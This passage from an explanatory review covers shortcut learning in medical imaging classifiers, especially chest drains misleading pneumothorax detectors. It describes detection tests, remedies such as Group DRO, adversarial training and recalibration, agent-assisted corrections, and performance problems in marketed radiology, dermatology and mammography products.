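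The subtraction may remove too much, for two reasons. The normal network also has access to the lungs, so it may not use everything the shuffled one learned. Disease can also change the brightness of an image, as when fluid turns part of a lung white, so the method may subtract real evidence. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the second possibility by running the shuffled networks on shuffled images from other hospitals. The average AUROC was 0.52, so little of what those networks had learned carried over.

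The method can also miss shortcuts. It detects the position of a marker or the shape of a tube only through their effect on overall brightness, so Ong Ly and colleagues warn that the estimate is not a lower bound. It also does not measure reliance on drains, because a drain shortcut may work equally well at the next hospital, and a correct estimate of external AUROC would then include the shortcut's contribution. The method is most useful as an early warning. If a network trained on shuffled images scores 0.80, the developer should investigate the data before trusting a score of 0.99.

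### When only the internal values are available

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a large existing model, which converts each image to a list of numbers called an embedding. They may receive the embeddings without access to the model. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) offer a free software package for this situation. It includes more than 20 shortcut detectors, and they tested 13 of these on embeddings alone. The user supplies the embeddings, the disease labels and labels for the suspected shortcut, and the package counts how many detectors find a link.

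Three of the 13 detectors raised an alarm on every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut, so Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving them out. Without them, the number of detectors reporting a shortcut for the patient's sex in CheXpert embeddings falls from between 6 and 8 of 13 to between 3 and 5 of 10. For age and race in MIMIC-CXR, it falls from 5 of 13 to 2 of 10. One of those two is probably a frequency detector, which also raised false alarms on every shortcut-free dataset with 512 numbers per image, so the evidence for age and race probably depends on the other detector alone.

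The chest X-ray tests covered sex, age and race, but not drains or other devices. Using several detectors helped, because simple probes easily found the patient's sex but missed race, which other detectors flagged. But finding a property in an embedding does not show that a later classifier will use it, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge.

ShortKit-ML is therefore most useful before there is a classifier to test, for example when a developer is choosing between existing models. Once there is a classifier, the labels the package requires are enough for a four-cell comparison, which directly measures the artefact's effect on the classifier's diagnoses.

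## Reducing a model's reliance on artefacts

Once a test has shown that a classifier relies on chest drains, the developer can change the training images, the way the network trains or the finished model's scores. The choice depends on what the developer has, because some remedies need more X-rays or a record of which images contain the artefact, and others need outlines of the disease. The least demanding remedy adjusts only the scores, so it also works on a model somebody else trained.

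### Collecting and balancing misaligned cases

The most direct remedy is to train on more images that contradict the shortcut. For pneumothorax, these are X-rays taken before a doctor inserted a drain, and X-rays of patients who have a drain but no air around the lung. A developer choosing among a patient's images can favour these, as Kina and Petersen did when they kept one image per patient. A developer who cannot find enough real cases can add edited images, as Kumar and colleagues did with PRISM, provided that the editing does not change how the disease appears.

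Another option is to give the existing misaligned images more weight. If N images are divided into four groups, one for each combination of disease and drain, each image in a group of size n_g gets the weight N/(4n_g). In the invented hospital with 10,000 X-rays, each of the 100 untreated pneumothoraces counts 25 times, each of the 190 disease-free images with a drain about 13 times, and each of the 9,310 images with neither 0.27 times. After weighting, half of the images show pneumothorax both with and without a drain, so predicting from the drain alone no longer reduces the penalty. The weighted prevalence is 50%, so the scores need the usual prevalence correction afterwards.

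Discarding images until the four groups are equal is simpler, but here it would leave only 400 of the 10,000. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) tested this kind of balancing in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. In their CheXpert training images, the pneumonia rate was 3.9% when the beam had passed from back to front and 2.1% when it had passed from front to back. To equalise the rates, they had to delete 77,117 images, 35% of the training data, and the AUROC on Stanford's own test images fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

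### Training with artefact labels

Fixed weights treat all four groups alike, even if the network finds one of them much harder. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average penalty in whichever group is currently worst:

min_θ max_g R_g(θ), where R_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ ) over the images in group g

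The training program keeps a weight q_g for each group. After each batch, it multiplies q_g by exp(ηR_g), where R_g is the group's penalty and η is a small constant, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with a high penalty therefore count for more in training.

The earlier example network, which outputs 0.68 for images with a drain and 0.01 for the others, has an average penalty of 0.09 over all images but 4.5 over the untreated pneumothoraces, so Group DRO would concentrate training on those cases. This can fail because the group is small. A large network can memorise 100 images, which brings their penalty close to zero even though new untreated cases still get low scores.

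Other methods penalise the network if its output reveals the artefact. Janizek and colleagues used an adversary, a small second network that receives only the pneumonia score s and tries to predict the direction of the beam, v. The two networks train in turn. The adversary first learns to predict v as well as it can, and the classifier then reduces

L = −log p(y | x) + λ log p(v | s)

The second term is low when the adversary gives the correct direction a low probability. After this training, the adversary predicted the direction no better than chance. The network's last layer still separated the two kinds of X-ray, but the pneumonia score no longer depended on the kind.

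This condition is too strict when the artefact and the disease are strongly linked. In the invented hospital, even a classifier that read the lungs perfectly would give high scores mostly to images with drains. The adversary could predict the drain from correct diagnoses, so the penalty would push the classifier towards mistakes. It is safer to require similar scores with and without the drain among diseased patients, and separately among disease-free ones. In Janizek and colleagues' data the problem was small, because the two pneumonia rates were only 1.8 percentage points apart.

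Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, apply a similar penalty inside the network. They divide its features into one part, f_y, that predicts the disease, and further parts, f_z, that predict the unwanted factors. Training reduces the mutual information between them:

I(f_y; f_z) = average of log[ p(f_y, f_z) / ( p(f_y) p(f_z) ) ]

This is zero when neither part contains information about the other. A separate network estimates it because the probabilities are too complicated to calculate directly.

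Fay and colleagues tested the method on telling younger from older people in brain scans and on detecting pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays. In the first two experiments, they linked each class to two factors, so that 90% of the class's training images had the same value for each factor. In the third, they linked effusion only to sex and left other factors as they were. The table gives the accuracy on images with the same links as in training, with the links reversed, and with no links.

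| Task and linked factors | Training | Same links | Reversed | No links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age from brain scans (sex, dataset) | Ordinary | 96% | 27% | 70% |
| | Rebalanced | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| | MIMM-X | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Effusion (sex, age) | Ordinary | 83% | 43% | 64% |
| | Rebalanced | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| | MIMM-X | 86% | 70% | 77% |
| Effusion (sex) | Ordinary | 85% | 57% | 72% |
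| | Rebalanced | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| | MIMM-X | 82% | 70% | 73% |

When test cases had the same links as the training data, MIMM-X lost 12 percentage points on the brain scans and about 4 in the last experiment, but gained about 4 in the other. Some loss is unavoidable because the shortcut had led to correct answers in such cases. But on the brain scans, plain rebalancing lost less than MIMM-X, and it scored almost 5 points higher than MIMM-X when there were no links. When the links were reversed, rebalancing was within a point of MIMM-X in all three experiments.

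Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the training set in the brain experiment. But it did so by reusing the same images, which takes more computing time but requires no new patients. The X-ray results are a stronger argument for MIMM-X, which kept about 8 points more accuracy on ordinary cases than rebalancing did. Both methods need a label for every unwanted factor, and the experiments did not include drains or other devices.

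An approach that takes much less computation is to retrain only the last layer of the trained network, on a small set of images with equal numbers from the four groups. The last layer determines how much each feature contributes to the score. If the earlier layers already detect both the drain and the edge of the lung, retraining can reduce the drain's influence and increase the lung edge's. This can't help if the network never learned to detect the lung edge.

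### Training without artefact labels for every image

In Just Train Twice, the developer trains a network briefly, lists the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those images. If the first network had learned exactly the drain rule, it would be wrong on the 100 untreated pneumothoraces and the 190 disease-free images with drains, which are all the misaligned cases. But the list also contains images with wrong labels. If 40 of the 100 untreated cases are mislabelled, as in the earlier example, those 40 get extra weight too. Developers also usually need some artefact labels to decide how much weight to add.

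Teacher distillation uses a small set of clean images instead. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, a "teacher" network trains on a fifth of the images, chosen to be free of the artefact and balanced between the classes. A "student" network then trains on the remaining images, in which the artefact accompanies the disease. Small classifiers attached to each layer estimate the disease probability, and the student has to match the teacher's estimates as well as the labels:

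L = cross-entropy + Σᵢ αᵢ KL( pᵢ ‖ qᵢ )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's estimates at layer i, and αᵢ is that layer's weight. The penalty discourages the overconfidence that an easy artefact produces.

The researchers added artificial artefacts to CheXpert images, either noise or a small square. The table gives the gap in sensitivity between aligned and misaligned pneumothorax cases when the artefact matched the label in 95% of training images. A gap of zero would mean the artefact made no difference.

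| Training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, varying place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, on clean images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Distillation still worked when the artefact matched the label perfectly, with gaps of 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04. Rebalancing and Group DRO could not work in that case because there were no misaligned images.

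The comparison is unfair to Group DRO and Just Train Twice, which ran with their inventors' recommended settings and no tuning for these images. Kumar and colleagues had better results with Group DRO when the artefacts were real medical devices. The artificial artefacts also made it easy to supply a clean teaching set. With real drains, someone would have to find enough images of untreated pneumothoraces to teach from, and the invented hospital has only 100. Nobody can pick out clean images before the artefact has been noticed.

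For models trained on images paired with text, Varma and colleagues search for the artefact automatically. They divide images into regions, cluster similar regions, and rank the clusters by how much they contribute to wrong answers. They then train the model further to rely on the relevant regions. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 8.2%, but that result comes from everyday photographs and simple pictures such as digits, and they checked medical models only qualitatively.

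### Outlining the disease

An outline marks the pixels that contain the evidence, so the developer does not need to know what else in the image could mislead the network. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested this with two prototypes built at Siemens Healthineers. In each, one part of the network draws the edge of the collapsed lung and another estimates the probability of pneumothorax. They ran both prototypes on 3,062 X-rays taken at a Munich hospital with the patient lying down. Of the patients with pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a chest tube, compared with 13% of those without pneumothorax.

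| | Earlier prototype | Final prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training pneumothoraces with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, all one-sided pneumothoraces | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, with a chest tube | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| AUROC, without a chest tube | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The gap between patients with and without tubes fell from 0.17 to 0.06. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, it was no longer statistically significant in the final prototype. The hardest task was distinguishing pneumothoraces without tubes from disease-free images with tubes. The earlier prototype did no better than chance at this, while the final one did significantly better for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm. Small ones remained a problem, perhaps because the training set included only those large enough to outline.

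Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines for the improvement, but they also changed the training images. The earlier prototype used one public collection, while 58% of the final one's images came from other clinical sites, including a few from the Munich hospital. The final prototype also used no pneumothorax labels taken from reports. The earlier prototype, with only about half of the cases outlined, scored 0.73, below the 0.78 of an established model trained without outlines, so partial outlining apparently achieved little. The results therefore support combining better images, better labels and outlines, but they don't show how much the outlines contributed.

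Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) also use location in *Reducing reliance on spurious features in medical image classification with spatial specificity*. Kina and Petersen describe this method as encouraging the model to base its prediction on the diseased region, which requires a box or outline around that region. They report that an ordinary network with recalibrated scores did better on SIIM-ACR, which would make expert outlines hard to justify if drains were the only concern. Outlines might still protect against artefacts that nobody has labelled, as Rueckel and colleagues suggest, though their experiments covered only chest tubes.

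### Recalibrating the scores

Kina and Petersen's remedy leaves the network unchanged. They divide the validation images by drain status and, within each group, weight the diseased and disease-free images as if there were equal numbers of both. They then fit a separate curve for each group that converts the network's score r into a new one, r′. The type of curve is called beta calibration:

log( r′/(1 − r′) ) = a log r − b log(1 − r) + c

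A new patient's score goes through the curve for patients with a drain or the curve for those without.

Of the two invented patients with identical lungs, the one with a drain scored 95% and the one without scored 10%. Recalibrating both groups to the same prevalence of 5% gives both patients a score of 34%, and using 50% instead gives both 91%. The choice of prevalence doesn't affect the ranking.

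Kina and Petersen tested this on CheXpert with a DenseNet-121 and two large pretrained medical models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. They left the pretrained models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each. The table gives the AUROC on aligned cases, then on misaligned ones.

| Model | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Scores recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
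| MedSigLIP | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.89 |

For the two pretrained models, recalibration made the misaligned result higher than the aligned one. The correction probably went so far that a drain now lowered the score.

Kina and Petersen conclude that the fault lies mainly in the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into a score, and not in the features. The DenseNet result supports part of this, because the features must have contained some information about the lungs. But an AUROC of 0.73 is also consistent with weak features. The study did not include a DenseNet trained on images without the shortcut, so it could not measure how much better the features could have been. Gradient starvation is a reason to expect that such training would have produced better features.

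Their other method applies the same idea during training. It adds a penalty on the difference in average score between images with and without drains, calculated separately for diseased and disease-free images:

L = cross-entropy + λ( ½σ₁ + ½σ₀ )

σ₁ is the standard deviation of the two groups' average scores among diseased images, and σ₀ is the same among disease-free ones. This meets the safer condition that the adversary on the overall score violates. It needs drain labels for training but not for new patients. With MedImageInsight, it gave 0.77 on aligned and 0.89 on misaligned cases, slightly better overall than recalibration.

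On the DenseNet, both of Kina and Petersen's methods did better than two methods that try to remove information about the drain from the features. Kina and Petersen argue that this removal can also discard information about the disease, because the drain and the disease occur together. The removal methods also have to change the features, so they can't be used when a developer has only a fixed pretrained model.

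Recalibration hardly changes how the network ranks patients within each group, those with drains and those without, and the aligned and misaligned AUROCs do not show this. If the network ranks an untreated pneumothorax below many healthy patients without drains, it will still do so after recalibration. The gain comes entirely from comparisons between patients with drains and patients without them. A hospital that wants to find untreated cases could get much the same benefit by setting a separate threshold for patients without drains. To rank those patients better, the developer has to improve the network.

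The new scores also no longer match the actual risk among the hospital's own patients. For example, the untreated patient who now scores 34% still has a 10% risk.

The method depends on knowing each patient's drain status. If someone wrongly recorded a drain for the untreated patient, the method would apply the wrong group's correction and change the original 10% to about 0.3%. A hospital could take drain status from its records or from a detector, but errors in either would affect the scores.

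The test sets were also small. With only 25 diseased and 25 disease-free CheXpert images in a comparison, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.73 runs from about 0.59 to 0.87. The improvement from 0.23 is therefore well supported, but small differences between the remedies are not. Repeating each experiment ten times measured the variation between training runs but did not reduce the uncertainty from the small test sets.

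### Software agents that find or correct the shortcut

In two experiments from 2026, agents (programs built on large language models that carry out a series of steps) did part of this work. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician told a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that chest drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier. The agent proposed training a drain detector to supply the drain labels that ChestX-ray14 lacks, and the clinician approved. The agent then combined the predicted labels with several remedies, including balancing the four groups and an adversary that makes the features less informative about drains.

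On the internal test, the share of false alarms that came from images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect. The AUROC on images without drains rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.87 to 0.96 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.70 to 0.90 on images from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan. Recalibration could not have produced this gain, since these comparisons involve only patients without drains. The agent made several changes at once, so it is unclear which was responsible.

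The corrected model detected 55% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain, compared with 68% in those without. The agent may have overcorrected the model, but some apparent misses may also be lungs that had re-expanded but were still labelled positive. The agent's user guide warns against using the model on patients with drains. It also justifies a threshold that favours specificity on the grounds that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. The clinician therefore still needs to check the agent's reasoning.

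In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find the shortcut. They trained a simple classifier on the features of a fixed X-ray model, RAD-DINO, using 576 CheXpert images with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the features down into 12,288 simpler patterns. From the 120 that best separated the two classes, Claude Opus 5.5 picked out those that seemed to show something other than pneumothorax. Besides drains, it identified heart-monitor leads, burned-in text and image borders.

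Fel and colleagues used these patterns to estimate a direction v in the feature space along which images with and without the artefact differ. If the classifier's weights are w, the simplest version of their penalty is

L = cross-entropy + λ(w · v)²

This makes the score less sensitive to movement along v, while the features can still record that a drain is present. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, possibly because drains vary in position and angle.

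Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33% with ordinary training and 56% with balanced training images. Several versions of the agent-guided penalty matched or exceeded 56%. The agent did not see any drain labels, but the method still depended on them, because the researchers used them to select the 600 images for estimating the directions and to choose the settings. Each test group had only 25 patients, so a result of 56% has a confidence interval of about 37% to 73%. Even the balanced classifier was too inaccurate in its worst group for clinical use.

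### Whether a correction holds at another hospital

The most direct evidence comes from Janizek and colleagues, who trained classifiers on Stanford's images and also tested them on MIMIC-CXR images from Boston. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training | Stanford | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Adversary | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Beam direction as an extra input | 0.79 | 0.72 |
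| Images deleted to equalise pneumonia rates | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The adversary lowered performance by 0.04 at Stanford and raised it by 0.04 in Boston. In the Stanford data, pneumonia was more common in back-to-front X-rays, the reverse of the usual pattern. Removing a link that is likely to differ elsewhere should improve performance at a new hospital. If the Boston data had shared Stanford's pattern, the adversary might have lowered performance at both hospitals. The Stanford figures are based on only 100 pneumonia images, and each result is an average of three training runs.

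Kina and Petersen report that corrections usually succeed only in part, citing *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) among their evidence. The effect of a correction varies between datasets and types of shortcut, and overall performance often suffers. Kina and Petersen's own recalibration still needs testing across collections, because they fitted and tested it within each one. The coding agent's model did improve on outside images, but the SIIM-ACR collection should not count as a new hospital. Rueckel and colleagues note that its images come from ChestX-ray14, which also supplied the agent's training data.

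A developer should therefore repeat the four-cell comparison at each new hospital, even if the model has passed it elsewhere. The results in the table come from different models and test images, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Requirement | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing the groups | Artefact label for each training image | Accuracy with links reversed: 43% to 70% (Fay and colleagues) | 5 to 11 points of accuracy on ordinary cases |
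| Group DRO | Artefact label for each training image | Reliance on devices: 0.76 to 0.22 (Kumar and colleagues) | No benefit for two of three artificial artefacts when untuned |
| Adversary | Artefact label for each training image | AUROC at a second hospital: 0.70 to 0.74 (Janizek and colleagues) | AUROC at the first: 0.79 to 0.75 |
| MIMM-X | Label for each unwanted factor | Accuracy with links reversed: 43% to 70% (Fay and colleagues) | Up to 12 points of accuracy on ordinary cases |
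| Retraining the last layer | Small balanced set with artefact labels | Misaligned AUROC: 0.23 to 0.45 (Kina and Petersen) | Aligned AUROC: 0.995 to 0.81 |
| Just Train Twice | Some artefact labels for tuning | Sensitivity gap: 0.79 to 0.67 for a moving square | Emphasises mislabelled images |
| Teacher distillation | Small set of clean images | Sensitivity gap: 0.91 to 0.09 for a fixed square | Less effective for noise; tested on artificial artefacts |
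| Outlines of the disease | Outlines checked by experts | AUROC without tubes: 0.60 to 0.83 (Rueckel and colleagues) | Expert time; training images also changed |
| Agent-guided penalty | Candidate patterns; artefact labels for settings | Worst-group accuracy: 33% to about 56% or more (Fel and colleagues) | Only 25 test patients per group |
| Recalibration by group | Scores, and drain status for every patient | Misaligned AUROC: 0.23 to 0.73 (Kina and Petersen) | Aligned AUROC: 0.995 to 0.73; same ranking within each group |

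## Failures in marketed products and clinical use

Researchers built most of the classifiers that relied on drains, markers or scanner noise for experiments, and they designed some of them to fail. A hospital buys a finished product, whose maker may have had better images and labels. The evidence about such products falls into three grades:

- Tests on stored images make up most of it. Some cover tens of thousands of patients, but few separate the results by artefact.
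- Observations in live care are scarcer. In several of them the product ran silently, meaning that clinicians did not see its output and it could not affect anybody's treatment.
- Documented harm is the weakest grade. None of the studies below traces an injury to a shortcut, and most could not have done so because the output never reached a clinician.

A product can also perform badly without using a shortcut, because its threshold is wrong, the images differ from those it was trained on, or the cases are harder. A poor result is evidence of a shortcut only if somebody varied the artefact or compared cases with and without it.

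### A product that detects pneumothorax without a drain

Annalise CXR, an Australian product that covers 124 findings, is the main counterexample to the claim that all pneumothorax classifiers fail on images without a chest drain. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested version 1.2 on 2,557 stored chest X-ray studies from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR (*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, 2021). Three chest radiologists, who could see each patient's earlier and later images, labelled the studies and separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the centre of the chest towards the other lung.

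| Studies included | Simple cases | AUROC, simple | Tension cases | AUROC, tension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No fracture or removed rib | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| Patient lying or half-sitting | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

In a comparison where no image contained a drain, the product detected simple pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.986 (95% confidence interval 0.979 to 0.992), so it did not depend on drains for this result. The research model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited had scored 0.77 on cases without a drain, though on different images.

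Seah and colleagues calculated each subgroup's AUROC from that subgroup's images alone, so they compared untreated pneumothoraces only with other images without drains. They report no separate result for images with a drain, and no false-alarm rate for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, although their counts imply that the test set contained at least 169 studies of such patients.

The overall AUROC would hardly reveal a failure to rank images of an untreated simple pneumothorax above images showing a drain but no simple pneumothorax. Such pairs make up only about 3% of all pairs, so the overall figure could still have been 0.98 even if the product had ranked them at random.

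Seah and colleagues counted a subgroup as no worse than average if its AUROC had fallen by less than 0.05, allowing for uncertainty. That margin is generous for a product this accurate. An AUROC of 0.981 means that 1.9% of pairs are in the wrong order, and a fall of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. The largest fall they measured was much smaller, at 0.013, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were lying down or half-sitting.

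Seah and colleagues credit the good result to the product's training labels, which marked drains, fractures and air under the skin as separate findings. Posture was the only one of the four features without its own training label, and it had the largest fall in performance. They call this circumstantial evidence, and it is weak, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Nobody trained the same network without the extra labels, so their explanation is untested.

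Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, whose audit had first exposed the drain problem. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result still needs confirming at outside hospitals.

### Comparisons between products

One product's results are a poor guide to how its competitors perform. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference paper in which Nash and colleagues at Oxford University Hospitals ran nine products on the same 394 chest X-rays. All nine had a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, and the lowest specificity was about 80%.

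The least sensitive product missed nearly half of the cases. It may have relied on chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax and so missed mainly untreated patients, but a high threshold for flagging a case or poor detection of small pneumothoraces could also explain the figure. The preview doesn't separate results for patients with and without drains, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

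AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes a larger comparison that Maiter and colleagues published in May 2026. They tested seven products, including Annalise's, on X-rays from 5,235 patients at one UK centre. About 1.4% of the patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray.

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
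| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| False alarms beyond those in radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

The sensitivities are consistent with a total of 72 visible cancers, of which one product found 15 and another found 56. Different thresholds probably explain part of the range in sensitivity, but they cannot explain the range in AUROC. The products also agreed poorly about which patients to flag (kappa 0.24).

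Three of the seven products detected more tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four detected fewer. In an editorial, Schaefer-Prokop and Schalekamp wrote that researchers should analyse why the products differ. The results are a reason to compare products before buying one, but without that analysis they are not evidence of shortcuts.

The reference standard can affect measured sensitivity as much as the choice of product does. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from patients who also had a CT scan. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them on the X-rays. A product that detected 90% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 90% if researchers counted only the visible abnormalities, but 50% if they counted all those confirmed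 by CT.

### False alarms from lines that look like a lung edge

A marketed product can mistake an artefact for disease even if it hasn't learned that the two occur together. A 2023 study compared four products, including a later version of Annalise's, on X-rays from 2,040 patients. Diagnostic Imaging reports that sensitivity was significantly lower for small pneumothoraces. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* shows one patient in whom all four products mistook a fold of skin for a pneumothorax.

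A skin fold makes a thin line on the X-ray, much like the edge of a collapsed lung, so the products most likely confused the two. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists other known causes of false alarms, including rib edges, the border of the heart, gas in the stomach and chest tubes.

Tubes are on that list, which complicates the test for a drain shortcut. A product may raise a false alarm because the side of a tube resembles the edge of a lung, or because it learned from its training images that drains accompany pneumothorax. Comparing the four combinations of disease and drain would show extra false alarms in either case. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by also testing images with feeding tubes and monitor cables. If resemblance is the cause, these should trigger false alarms too, whereas a learned association should produce the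 most false alarms with drains.

### One melanoma product in Germany and Australia

Moleanalyzer pro, made by the German company FotoFinder, gives a skin lesion a score from 0 to 1 and treats a score of about 0.5 or more as suspicious. It has the strongest evidence of any product that an artefact affects its scores. Winkler and colleagues used it in their study of false alarms on lesions next to surgical ink, according to *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025).

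In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested the product on a different change, from magnified dermoscopic images to ordinary close-ups. The maker had trained it only on dermoscopic images. They used 350 lesions from the archive of a Heidelberg hospital, each with both types of image.

| Images and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
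| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dermoscopic, usual threshold | 88.2% | 69.0% | 0.87 |
| Close-up, usual threshold | 60.5% | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Close-up, threshold lowered to 0.31 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 0.78 |

Both images show the same lesion, so the fall in sensitivity came from the type of image rather than from harder cases. Vollmer and colleagues had cropped the close-ups to reduce the influence of skin markings. Lowering the threshold recovered only a third of the lost sensitivity, and even that may be an overestimate, because they chose the new threshold on the same images they used to measure the gain.

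The Australian study tested the product on patients at two skin-cancer clinics in Queensland between 2021 and 2024. Four experienced general practitioners examined 325 people and photographed 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma. They removed each lesion and sent it to a pathologist, who confirmed 114 melanomas. The doctors requested the product's score only after the consultation, so it did not influence care.

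Moleanalyzer flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63%, and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions, a specificity of 54%. The AUROC was 0.62 at one clinic and 0.60 at the other. Of all the lesions, 31% were melanomas. Among those that the product flagged the share was 38%, and among those that it cleared it was 23%, so the score would have told the doctors very little. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages from its table of counts, which is the safer source.)

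American and European studies of the same product had found sensitivities of 82% to 97%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not suit Australian patients. They also mention that public image collections contain few people with dark skin, but this cannot explain their result, because all but one of their patients had one of the three lightest skin types.

Differences in the lesions are a more likely cause. Experienced doctors had already picked out every lesion as suspicious, which excluded harmless moles that are easy to recognise. The melanomas in Queensland were also early. Of the 114, 85 had not grown beyond the top layer of skin, and the rest were no more than 1 mm deep. In Heidelberg, only 18 of 106 melanomas were recorded as confined to the top layer.

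This mix can explain only part of the gap. The product detected 60% of the confined melanomas in Queensland and 72% of the invasive ones. With Heidelberg's proportions of the two types, those rates would give a sensitivity of about 70%, but the product detected 92% of melanomas on dermoscopic images there. Thicker tumours, different cameras or the selection of archive images could explain the rest. Miller and colleagues did not compare images with and without ink, hair or rulers, so their study shows a serious failure in clinical conditions but does not show that a shortcut caused it.

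### When the mammography machine changes

The clearest example of equipment affecting a product comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Mia, made by the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, reads mammograms and advises whether to recall a woman for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019. The study belongs in the first grade of evidence, although the images came from consecutive patients and so resembled routine work.

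Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the threshold preset by its maker, Kheiron, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of machine, so the researchers gave the company a sample of local examinations to calculate a new threshold. When they applied it, they noticed that the recall rate jumped partway through the period.

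| Monthly recall rate | Before the jump | After the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The jump coincided with a software upgrade to the mammography machines. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and Mia's recall rate rose on each machine when that machine was upgraded. Mia did not change during the study, and the human reader's recall rate stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the upgrade caused the jump, because a change in the patients would not have matched the upgrade dates of each machine.

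The change in Mia's results after the upgrade is weaker evidence of a shortcut. The upgrade altered the images in several ways, and nobody established which change affected Mia or whether the altered property had accompanied cancer in the training data. A network's scores can also shift because the new images are unlike its training images.

Using separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade reduced Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. Mia then detected 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% of the women. The product was still useful after this correction, but a service using the preset threshold would have recalled nearly half of the women it screened.

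Google had a similar experience when it ran its own mammography system on current patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the system on stored images from 115,973 women at five English screening services. The recall rate was 6.3% on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model the Aberdeen researchers studied.

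The team then ran the system silently at 12 London screening sites, on 9,266 women, in the winter of 2023–24, aiming to keep its recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks the recall rates were far too high, so the team raised the threshold.

| | System, first threshold | Human reader | System, new threshold | Human reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
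| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
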